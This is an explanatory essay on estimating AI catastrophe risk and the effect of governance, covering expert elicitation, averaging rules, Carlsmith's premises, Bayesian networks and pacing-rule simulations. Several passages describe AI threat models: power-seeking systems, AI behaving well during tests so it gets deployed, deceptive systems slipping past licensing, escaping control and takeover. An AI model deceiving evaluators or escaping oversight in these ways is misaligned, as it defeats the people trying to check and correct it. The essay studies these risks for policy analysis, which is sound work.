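A well-run elicitation starts with an event clear enough that two people who disagree now would agree in 2030 about whether it had happened. "More than a million deaths" comes close to meeting that standard, although they might still disagree about how many deaths to blame on AI. The panel's scale also counts a "global breakdown of truth and trust" as catastrophic, but that event is not defined clearly enough to meet the standard.

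Experts should then write down their first answers in private, before a senior or talkative colleague influences them. The feedback that follows should include reasons as well as numbers, because an expert who learns only that most people said 10% may move towards 10% without learning anything about AI. The Delphi panel received histograms, comments and AI-written summaries of the comments. The summary for AI that pursues its own goals used the words "skepticism dominates" to describe the mood about pragmatic mitigations, and this wording could have nudged people. Later rounds of the survey also came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave a number unchanged.

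Other protocols allow more conversation. In the IDEA protocol, experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group and then privately revise them, and the organisers average the revised estimates. In the Sheffield method, a facilitator helps the group agree on one probability distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to the discussion. Discussion quickly exposes misunderstandings, such as two people picturing different mitigations, but it gives confident speakers more influence than an anonymous survey does.

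None of this shows which experts give good probabilities. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that tests experts with calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside a good expert's ranges, one above and one below, and the rest should split evenly around the middle estimates.

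Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, stray from the expected pattern at least as far as the expert being scored. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1. If the true value falls outside the expert's ranges six times, three on each side, the score is about 0.10, and with twelve misses it is about one in a million. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by another that rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

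Applying the method to AI catastrophe would be hard, because the calibration questions have to resemble the real one. An expert could make a checkable prediction of how many AI incidents a public database will record next quarter, but a good score may be weak evidence that the expert can judge the probability of events that have never happened. A poor score would still be a warning about overconfidence. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over forecasters with a track record because assessing the 24 risks requires technical knowledge, and they accept that this may have made their panel's probabilities less well calibrated.

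### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the risk of catastrophe under business as usual at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 20.3%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean, the cube root of 1 × 10 × 50, is 7.9%. If the same experts answer 0.5%, 5% and 30% for pragmatic mitigations, the difference in risk between the two scenarios also depends on which average is used.

| Rule | Business as usual | With mitigations | Risk gap | Relative fall |
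|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3% | 11.8% | 8.5 points | 42% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 7.9% | 4.2% | 3.7 points | 47% |

The gap in percentage points is more than twice as large in the top row as in the bottom row, but the relative fall is nearly the same. An advocate could therefore make governance look more valuable by citing the mean.

The mean is the natural choice for someone who thinks one of the three experts is right but has no idea which. It depends heavily on high answers. The third expert supplies 50 of the 61 points, and if that answer rose to 80%, the mean would reach 30.3% while the median stayed at 10%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low answers. If the first expert said 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would drop to 1.7%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero regardless of the other answers.

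Another problem with the geometric mean is that the chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it no longer add up to 100%. The three experts' chances of avoiding catastrophe are 99, 90 and 50%, with a geometric mean of 76.4%, which makes only 84.3% when added to the 7.9% risk. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead avoids this and gives a risk of 9.4%. Medians would have caused the same problem in the Delphi study, because the medians of five levels need not add up to 100%, whereas the means always do. This is a good practical reason for using means, but they are also the averages most sensitive to a few very worried experts, and the panel's headline figures are means. The choice of average matters even more when an estimate multiplies several averaged steps.

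### Language models as respondents

An AI system can give a probability in seconds, much faster than a survey of experts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The question was how probable it is that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk asked every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered, for a total of 3,330 queries costing about $35.

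The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so whether their combined estimate is above or below the models' depends on whether the median or the mean is used.

The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk points out that their training data probably included published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Adding more answers hardly helps if they share the same source of error. If the errors of n respondents have a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent respondents. For 241 models and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is about two.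 Human experts who read the same reports have this problem too, but the wide spread of the researchers' answers suggests that they at least draw on different assumptions.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive. Kauk uses price as a rough proxy for capability and considers whether the better models might have some insight into what they can do. The result is consistent with that idea, but also with differences in training. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best guess, although it raised the upper end of their stated ranges.

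Language models could do some of the preparation for an expert panel. The Delphi team tested its questionnaire on six people who thought aloud as they filled it in, and models could try hundreds of alternative wordings to find those that change the answers. Kauk used a single English prompt, so we don't know how much the 10% figure depends on wording. An analyst could also give models calibration questions about events after their training ended and use Cooke's method to weight their answers. But models can't supply the unpublished knowledge of someone who works inside a company or a regulator, and averaging their answers would hide the disagreement that a panel is meant to reveal.

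Kauk's question doesn't mention governance, so the answers give a single figure and no risk gap. Asking the models about both Delphi scenarios would produce a gap, but newer models may have been trained on the Delphi study, so their gap could be little more than a copy of the panel's.

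## Network models: governance as one cause among several

Greenblatt's table and the expert panel both match descriptions of governance to probabilities of catastrophe without explaining the steps in between. A network model breaks the path to catastrophe into separate events and gives each one a probability, so an author can say which events governance would change. Most published models for AI build on a chain of six premises from 2021, which doesn't mention governance.

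### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concerns AI that makes plans, understands what power would allow it to do, and outperforms the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.

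| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Harmful failure: some deployed systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
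| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it being true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six hold, about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had warned from the start that the numbers "should be held very lightly", because the premises are too imprecise for a real forecast.

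Carlsmith estimated the overall risk, so his 65% for harmful failure, for example, already includes a guess about how strictly governments will regulate AI. He set aside which interventions would lower the risk, but in discussing the premises he says a good deal about where governance could act.

### Where governance could act on the chain

Governance most obviously affects the decision to deploy a system, which determines much of the chance of a harmful failure. Carlsmith divides that decision into what developers believe about a system's safety and what they stand to gain or lose by releasing it. Compulsory testing could change their beliefs, and legal liability could change their incentives. Without such rules, a company may find it worthwhile to take a risk that is terrible for everyone else, much as a power station can profit from emissions that harm other people. Competition makes this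 worse, and so does a growing number of developers, since only one of them has to be careless. But Carlsmith points out that drug companies also compete to be first and have not abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and market pressure.

An important weakness of testing rules is that an AI system has a reason to behave well during tests if deployment would serve its goals. A certificate may therefore show only that the system can identify what inspectors are looking for. People may also deploy a system despite their suspicions because it is so useful.

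Governance could also help people contain a failure before it grows into disempowerment. After a serious incident, governments might order recalls, pass laws or agree on an international ban. Carlsmith gives nuclear power as a precedent, since accidents led countries such as the United States to use less of it. He also gives climate change as a discouraging precedent. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem has continued to grow. Warnings about AI may also become rarer as systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, and rapid progress would leave less time to respond to any that occur.

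Governments also have some influence on the earlier premises. Limits on computing hardware could delay when anyone can afford to build such systems, and public research could make safe ones easier to build. The last premise is mostly a judgement about value, which regulators can't change.

Suppose a licensing law halves the chance of a harmful failure, from 65% to 32.5%. If nothing else changes, the overall risk also halves, from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the probability of any other premise would have the same effect, so a government can't decide which premise to work on from the multiplication alone. The choice depends on what each change would cost and how likely it is to succeed.

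But the later premises probably would change, because each is conditional on the earlier ones. Licensing would mainly catch clumsy failures, so the AI systems that got past it would tend to be deceptive ones, which are harder to stop afterwards. If the chance of disempowerment after a harmful failure therefore rose from 40% to 60%, the overall risk would be 3.9%, and the law would reduce the risk by only half as much as it first appeared to. Alternatively, the licensing agency might also be good at shutting down dangerous systems after release. If that lowered the chance of disempowerment to 20%, the overall risk would be 1.3%. Anyone who represents a policy by changing one premise therefore has to reconsider all the later ones.

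### A model with sliders

In 2023 Martin, Chrisman and Englander turned the six premises into an interactive model, which they described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They hoped it would help people who disagree about AI find exactly where they disagree. Their precedent was a long dispute over decommissioning oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan that California then wrote into law.

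The user sets a slider for each premise, and the model multiplies the six values. It also contains estimates from experts whom Open Philanthropy asked to review the original report. Their median estimate of the risk was 9.15%, although a few were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown. Another part of the model covers general reasons for trusting or doubting this kind of argument, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology, and the user decides how much weight to give these against the six premises. The model can also replace each single estimate with a range.

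Martin, Chrisman and Englander list estimating the value of policies as one purpose of such models, but the model they describe has no item for governance, and they report no estimate of what any policy would achieve. A user can imitate a policy by moving a slider, but the resulting fall in risk comes entirely from the user's guess about how far to move it.

The description of the model nearly addresses governance in two places. Its list of conditions for a catastrophe includes an inadequate human response to a dangerous system. It also reports that participants in a later workshop found the chances of large-scale damage and takeover hard to estimate because they had to average over very different worlds: some where earlier accidents had provoked a strong reaction, some where people had safe AI to defend themselves with, and some where a dangerous system appeared without warning. A conditional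 probability table would list those worlds in separate rows.

The post also describes a possible error it calls "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard other people will work to prevent a disaster. A warning usually describes what will happen if nobody acts. Someone who treats it as a prediction implicitly gives that level of governance a weight of 100%. In the invented table at the start, this would mean reporting the 30% risk under weak governance as the overall risk, instead of 21%.

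One commenter on the post suggested that an economist would instead want a model that works out how AI companies, regulators and thieves would respond to their incentives. A slider can record that a law halves the chance of a harmful failure, but not how companies would react to the law.

### Pilditch's Bayesian network

Real events can have several causes and several effects. A **Bayesian network** can represent this, whereas a chain gives each event only one place in a fixed sequence. The network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each item in it has a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of its direct causes' states.

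Pilditch, in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, built a network of 11 true-or-false items. He says he is an expert in modelling complex inferences but not in AI, so he took estimates from others where he could and marked the rest as placeholders. He organised the network like a murder case. A misaligned AI needs the means to cause a catastrophe, a motive (harmful goals) and an opportunity (escape from human control). The AI also has to exist, and a catastrophe is far more likely if someone wants to deploy it.

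Five items have no causes in the network, and Pilditch gave them these probabilities for 2070:

- 65% that advanced AI is technically and financially feasible to build
- 65% that a workable design exists
- 50% that the people using it can't recognise its dangerous features
- 40% that they don't understand the setting where they install it well enough to notice misuse
- 20% that this setting, such as an economy or an army, gives the AI enough access to cause a catastrophe

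The network then gives a 1.68% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. If someone has built advanced AI by 2070, the estimate of the risk by that year rises to 5.32%.

Several of these items share causes, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. According to the tables, the chances of harmful goals and of escaping control are each 44.2%, and the chance of having the means is 13%. Multiplying these gives 2.5%, but all three require a workable design, so the product counts the 65% chance of a design three times. Once a design exists in a setting that gives it enough access, the other conditions are much more likely, and the correct chance of having all three is 6.1%.

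Governance doesn't appear in Pilditch's network either, but rules could plausibly change three of the five starting items. Compulsory evaluations could make dangerous features easier to recognise. Audits could help operators understand the settings they work in, and a ban on connecting AI to weapons or power stations could limit its access. The next table, which is not Pilditch's, halves each of those probabilities in turn. It uses only his central estimates, which give a starting risk of 1.58%, slightly below the result of his simulation.

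| Change to the 2070 inputs | Risk of catastrophe | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58% | |
| Operators misunderstand the setting: 40% to 20% | 1.39% | 12% |
| Users can't recognise the dangers: 50% to 25% | 0.90% | 43% |
| The setting gives enough access: 20% to 10% | 0.79% | 50% |
| All three changes | 0.40% | 75% |

In the network, unlike in the chain, the effect of halving an input depends on where the input sits, so comparing these effects gives some guidance about where to act. Better understanding of the setting helps only a little, because Pilditch thinks harmful goals and loss of control are at least 60% likely even when operators understand it well.

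The large benefit from recognising dangers also depends on his assuming only a 1% chance that people would still have enough incentive to build and deploy an AI they knew had harmful goals and could escape control. Carlsmith expects much less restraint, since some developers will accept known risks for profit, power or an advantage over a rival. If the figure were 40%, halving the chance of hidden dangers would reduce the risk from 2.24% to 1.90%, a relative fall of 15% instead of 43%. In that case, evaluations would reduce the risk much less unless a law also stopped people from deploying systems that fail them.

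### Extracting networks from texts

Building a network by hand takes a long time. In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tries to use a language model for much of the work. The system reads a paper and first records which claims support which others, then assigns a probability to each claim and relationship. The result is a Bayesian network that people can inspect and correct.

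To see how closely human readers would agree, Meyer had two people extract a network by hand from a paper about near-term AI as a risk factor. They found very similar causal structures but differed by up to 30 percentage points on some probabilities. The paper gave little indication of how likely its claims were. When it says that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", for example, Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could choose anything from 40% to 70%. Each reader needed four to six hours, while the software took under two minutes, but the software can't recover a probability that the original author never had in mind. Meyer leaves a full test of the system to work after the thesis.

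Meyer also explains how to represent a policy in a network. An analyst can change a probability, add new items such as a review board, or enter a range if the policy's effect is uncertain. In his example, developers must obtain a safety certificate before deployment. He assumes the chance of someone deploying a misaligned system falls from 70% to between 10 and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

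This is a hypothetical example, and its result follows almost directly from its assumption. Cutting the chance of deployment from 70% to 15% is a 79% reduction, and reducing a 5% risk by 79% leaves 1.1%. The thesis bases its estimate of the certificate's effectiveness on unspecified "similar regulations in other domains". It also attributes the 70% to Carlsmith, although that figure matches none of his six probabilities. Anyone who doubts that inspectors could recognise a deceptive system will reject the conclusion, even if the software extracted the rest of the network accurately.

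Volunteers on a research programme published a simpler online tool in 2026, which divides the future into branches that can't overlap. Users first say how likely AI is to make a catastrophe more probable. They then say whether the danger comes mainly from one AI system or several and, if one, whether that system understands and expects the harm. Early commenters noticed that the tool has no question about how likely governments are to take the danger seriously. One of them counted the prospect of a strong treaty banning dangerous AI among the two most important questions. The omission is partly to save space, because the tree has five end points and adding a first question with three governance levels would turn them into fifteen.

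### How many numbers a network needs

Conditional probability tables grow quickly as causes are added. Suppose catastrophe depends on governance, competition, the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe, and each has three levels. The table needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rows, one for each combination. An expert who spent five minutes on each row would need nearly seven hours, and a fifth cause with three levels would bring the total to 243 rows. Many rows would describe combinations that are hard to imagine, such as strong governance alongside reckless competition.

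Networks avoid some of this through conditional independence. Two items are conditionally independent if, once certain other facts are known, learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. In Pilditch's network, the cost of computing affects the chance of catastrophe only through whether someone builds advanced AI. Once we know that someone has built it, the cost no longer matters, so the catastrophe table doesn't need to include it. Without such assumptions, 11 true-or-false items would require 2,047 separate numbers. His tables contain 73, and many of those are zeros that follow from logic. For example, 30 of the 32 rows in the catastrophe table describe cases where the AI doesn't exist or lacks a means, motive or opportunity.

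Where an author puts governance in the network therefore matters. Making a three-level governance item a direct cause of catastrophe would expand that table from 32 rows to 96. Making it a cause of the three starting items that rules could change would add only six numbers, because each of those items would need three probabilities instead of one. However, this second version assumes that governance affects the outcome only through those three items. If a government could also shut down a system that had already escaped, the network would leave out that benefit.

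Another shortcut is to fill in the rows with a formula. The **noisy-OR rule** assumes that each cause has its own chance of producing the catastrophe and that any one of them is enough. Suppose that the background risk is 1% and that three dangers may be present. Reckless competition has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the theft of a powerful AI model 10%, and weak oversight 5%. If all three are present, the world avoids catastrophe only if the background risk and all three dangers fail to cause one. The risk is therefore

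1 − (0.99 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 32.3%.

For a danger that is absent, the author leaves out its factor. Four numbers are enough to fill all eight rows:

| Dangers present | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Weak oversight | 6.0% |
| Theft | 10.9% |
| Competition | 20.8% |
| Theft and weak oversight | 15.4% |
| Competition and weak oversight | 24.8% |
| Competition and theft | 28.7% |
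| All three | 32.3% |

The rule reduces the number of probabilities needed, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of causes. For ten true-or-false causes, a full table would need 1,024 rows, but the rule would need only 11 numbers. The example with four causes at three levels would need nine numbers instead of 81, one for the background risk and two for each cause, giving its strength at its middle and worst levels.

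The rule assumes that the causes act independently, so the chance that theft leads to catastrophe is the same whether or not companies are competing recklessly. Governance often violates this assumption because it acts on several causes at once. In the table, replacing weak oversight with strong oversight while the other two dangers remain lowers the risk by 3.6 points, from 32.3% to 28.7%. But a competent regulator would probably make the other dangers less harmful too. If strong oversight also cut their strengths by a quarter, to 15% for competition and 7.5% for theft, the risk would fall to 22.2%, a drop of 10.1 points, which is nearly three times as large.

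An author can fix the rule by giving competition and theft one strength under weak oversight and another under strong oversight. This takes six numbers in the example, only two fewer than the full table, but with ten other dangers it would take 22 numbers instead of 2,048 rows. The unmodified rule treats governance as one more danger on the list, which leaves out most of what supporters of governance believe it can do.

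### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Critics of multi-step estimates object that almost any conclusion looks unlikely if an author divides it into enough premises. People seldom give a premise a probability above 90%. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%, and ten at 80% multiply to 11%. Someone who wanted the risk to look small could keep adding plausible steps.

Carlsmith acknowledges this danger but notes that a short argument has the opposite problem, since it may hide steps that all need to happen. He therefore restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of what has to go right, and made his answers agree across the versions. For example, his estimates for the last three premises together imply a 24.7% chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists and is hard to make safe. Someone who accepted those three estimates but put the combined chance at 40% when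 asked directly would have contradictory beliefs. Using the three estimates would give an overall risk of 5.1%, while using the direct answer would give 8.3%. The comparison doesn't show which is right, but the person would have reason to reconsider both the three estimates and the direct answer.

A chain can also mislead because people forget to update on the earlier premises, as the example of governance shows. Suppose weak and strong governance are equally likely and affect two of the premises as follows. The numbers are invented, but their averages match Carlsmith's.

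| | Weak governance | Strong governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful failure | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chance that a failure leads to disempowerment | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall risk, with the other premises unchanged | 12.4% | 0.8% | 6.6% |

Multiplying the averages gives 5.1%, but the correct overall risk is 6.6%, because a trillion-dollar failure is evidence that governance is weak. Such a failure raises the probability of weak governance from 50% to 69%, and the chance of disempowerment after it is about 52%. An author who took this into account would have entered 52% in the chain and got the right answer, while one who considered only how well people would respond on average would have entered 40%. Separating the governance levels removes the need for this adjustment and shows a difference in risk of nearly 12 percentage points between them, which the chain does not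 show.

The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. Powerful AI could do terrible harm even if one of the six premises were false, for example if safe systems were easy to build but a careless group built an unsafe one. Carlsmith says his argument leaves out other AI risks. The total risk from AI should therefore be higher than the product, but the six premises can't be used to estimate how much higher.

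Some researchers instead list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival required six things, each 90% likely once the others were in place, the probability of survival would be 53% and the risk 47%. The same reluctance to assign probabilities above 90% now makes the risk look large. Martin, Chrisman and Englander discuss the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who defends this approach because many groups are developing AI and any of them might cause a disaster. Others reply that humanity has usually got through dangers without meeting a fixed list of conditions. The workshop participants thought the six premises lean towards optimism, but didn't think switching to the pessimistic version would solve the problem.

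The choice greatly affects how much a single policy appears to reduce the risk. In the chain of six premises, a policy that completely prevented harmful failures would remove the entire 5.1% risk, because catastrophe requires every premise to hold. If survival depends on six conditions, each 90% likely to hold, a policy that made one of them certain would raise the chance of survival only from 53% to 59%. It would remove about an eighth of the risk, because the other five conditions could still fail.

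## Simulated regimes: pacing rules and the risk they are said to remove

None of the network models represents the passage of time, so they can't show the effect of delaying AI development by a year. A simulation can track capability, safety research and danger month by month under a given rule. The best-known estimates from such simulations are for "pacing", which means controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the tools needed for pacing.

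### Four rules and two probabilities

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four rules. The simplest is a temporary pause, which could, for example, require companies to use all their computing power (compute) to serve customers and none to improve their best models. The second sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results companies publish. With publication, auditors don't have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can read.

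The third rule, an age limit, lets companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, which slows the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Under the fourth, outside assessors with deep access to each company estimate its risk, and the government caps that risk, for example at 1% existential risk per month. The project calls this safety-case-based pacing and thinks it would be the best rule if assessors did it well. The main reason is that minimum shares provide most of their extra time early, when AI is still fairly weak, whereas a risk cap slows companies late, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI can help more with safety.

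The project used its own forecasting model to simulate minimum shares and the age limit. It assumed that companies would spend the remaining 5% of compute on capabilities and that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The simulation projects capability over time but doesn't calculate the chance of survival. It shows that the age limit allows faster progress than minimum shares at low capability and slower progress at high capability.

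The AI Futures Project gives the probabilities "for the sake of example", as estimates that its imagined assessors might reach. They concern the "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the safety-case regime, the risk falls to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The project gives no probability for the other three rules.

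In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes a simpler model of the same takeoff. The delays in the next table come from applying his equations to the project's example settings and assuming a length for the pause, so they are neither his results nor the project's.

| Rule | Setting | Delay to the end of takeoff | Risk of takeover in the worked example |
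|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full speed, 18 months | None | 75% |
| Pause | 12 months at the start | About 5 months | None given |
| Minimum shares | 70% customers, 25% safety | 10 to 15 months | None given |
| Age limit | 9 months | About 7.5 months | None given |
| Risk cap | About 1% per company per month | Depends on the danger | About 40% |

In Gan's model, the pause delays the end of takeoff by less than half its length, because compute keeps doubling every six months and companies restart with four times as much as they had before the pause. The range for minimum shares depends on whether published safety research also helps capabilities.

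A delay reduces risk only if people use the time well. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a later proposal from the same organisation, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would create a one-year delay. They consider this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

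Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post mostly disputed whether the rules would ever exist. One argued that no current statute authorises them and that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, while the project's own median estimates for automated coding run from 2027 to 2030. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. This dispute affects how much weight to give a governance level, but the 40% could be right whichever commenter is correct. A third objection concerns the risk itself, because assessors currently depend on companies' permission and a company could withdraw access just when an audit threatened its training plans. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, thinks nearly all pacing rules need audited reports of how companies use their compute, since a company could otherwise do forbidden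 research on unmonitored chips.

### From probabilities to hazards

The **hazard** is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here catastrophe means losing control of AI permanently. Monthly hazards add up over time, which probabilities don't. If the total, or cumulative hazard, is H, then the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H), and therefore H = −ln(1 − P).

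A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The 75% risk at full speed corresponds to H = −ln(0.25) = 1.39, and the 40% risk under the safety-case regime corresponds to H = −ln(0.60) = 0.51.

The regime removes 63% of the hazard but only 47% of the probability. At high risk levels, much of the hazard falls in worlds that would have been lost anyway, so the probability falls by a smaller fraction than the hazard does. For example, halving a hazard of 1.39 lowers the risk from 75% to 50%, not to 37.5%. If the full-speed risk were 25%, removing the same 63% of the hazard would leave a risk of about 10%. The risk gap would then be 15 points instead of 35, although the regime would be equally effective.

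The conversion also shows whether 1% a month is consistent with the 40% total risk. Three companies at 1% each add 0.03 to the cumulative hazard every month, which reaches 0.51, or a 40% risk, after 17 months. The two figures therefore agree only if the takeoff lasts about as long as it would at full speed. A monthly cap limits how fast risk accumulates, but a longer takeoff gives it more months to accumulate. If the regime stretches the takeoff by a year, to 30 months, an average of 1% per company leads to H = 0.90 and a 59% risk. Holding the total to 40% would require an average of 0.57%.

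A risk cap is also an awkward way to define a level of governance, because if companies truly stay under the cap, their risk follows from the definition by arithmetic. In practice, a government can only cap the assessors' estimates. If assessors detected only half of the true hazard, an estimated hazard of 0.51 would really be 1.02, and the risk would be 64% instead of 40%. The AI Futures Project accepts that the rule relies on accurate assessors and expects companies to pressure them to give low estimates.

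### Why the model can't confirm the 40%

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. In his model,

monthly hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

The first term, h, is state hazard, the danger of having AI of the current capability in the world for a month. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a more capable model, and k is that danger per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every additional 0.69 units of it halves both hazards, now and for all later models.

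In this model, slowing down exposes people to state hazard for more months, while the step hazard of reaching a given capability is the same at any speed. Extra time helps only because researchers keep building S while they wait. Gan assumes that the two hazards contribute equally at full speed and that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which AI crosses in roughly the last three months.

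The value of delay therefore depends on how quickly safety research adds to S, and nobody has measured this. Gan works backwards from the 40%. He treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stops growing and safety research continues at its usual 5% of compute. Then he looks for the learning rate that makes the final risk 40%. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper, sets out the calculation:

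- A learning rate of 0.086 a month removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month.
- Twelve months add 1.03 units of knowledge, which multiply later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356.
- The full-speed hazard shrinks from 1.386 to 0.356 × 1.386 = 0.493.
- Waiting for a year adds 0.018 of state hazard, so the total is 0.511, or a 40% risk.

The same procedure would reproduce any other judgement about the regime equally well. The next table solves Gan's equation for two alternatives.

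| Risk judged to remain under the regime | Learning rate that fits | Later hazard removed per month of research |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.157 | 14.5% |
| 40% | 0.086 | 8.3% |
| 60% | 0.037 | 3.6% |

If the worked example had given 60%, the model would have returned 60%, so anyone who cites the two as separate sources for the 40% is counting one judgement twice. Gan acknowledges this and says his numbers show what the project's judgements imply and are not estimates.

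The model can give new information about rules that Gan didn't use to fit it, including the risk cap. Gan finds that, with no rival, a monthly cap lowers the risk from 75% to 65%. The companion paper's settings explain why the reduction is so small. Gan chose a cap of 4.9% a month for the whole industry, about 1.6% for each of three companies, because it uses up exactly a year of delay. At full speed, the monthly hazard reaches this cap in month 13, when the cumulative hazard is about 0.20. If companies then run at the cap until month 30, they add 17 × 0.049 = 0.83, for a total of 1.03, or a risk of about 64%.

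The model gives 40% for a pause that stands in for the safety-case regime, and 65% for a rule much closer to the regime the 40% was originally about. These figures don't quite contradict each other, because the AI Futures Project expects assessors to reward safer designs, closer monitoring and the withdrawal of models caught misbehaving, whereas companies in Gan's model can only slow down and do more safety research. The 25-point difference would have to come from those additional measures or from a stricter cap, and the worked example doesn't separate their effects.

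### When a rival keeps racing

Gan then adds a second country. It starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying or learning from the leader's work. Those gains shrink to zero as it catches up, so it would need 12 months to reach a leader that stopped completely. It races throughout and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. In the main version, whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI for defence. The last column of the table gives results without that assumption, so both takeoffs run to the end.

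| Leader's policy while the rival races | Global risk | From the leader's AI | From the rival's AI | Global risk if both takeoffs run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk cap | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Age limit on models used for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Minimum shares, with 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
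| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

Without a rival, the cap lowers the leader's risk to 65% and the age limit lowers it to 68%. With a racing rival, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the age limit raises it to 87%. Both rules lower the chance that AI from the leader's companies causes the catastrophe from 67% to about 50%, so an assessor who looked only at those companies would report an improvement.

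Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. The rival, which has much less safety knowledge, then has time to almost catch up. Minimum shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff and do far better. This result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's reason for preferring a risk cap, which was that it slows companies late. Both arguments can be sound under different conditions, since a late slowdown is attractive if nobody is close behind.

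The increase in risk depends on the assumption that the first takeoff to finish ends the danger for everyone, so that slowing the leader prolongs the danger. If both takeoffs run to the end, the cap leaves the risk at 99% and the age limit lowers it slightly, to 97%. The simulated rival also follows a fixed plan, so it keeps racing even if the leader's restraint gives it a reason to slow down. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would copy American rules, and points out that China would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

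Other work suggests that the United States could pace without being overtaken. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. It concludes that restricting American companies' compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) relies on an American compute advantage of about nine to one. These arguments are less reassuring about the danger Gan describes. In his simulation, the leader stays ahead under both the cap and the age limit. Under the cap, however, the rival at one point gets close enough to catch up within 1.5 months if the leader stopped, and a rival that close also has dangerous AI.

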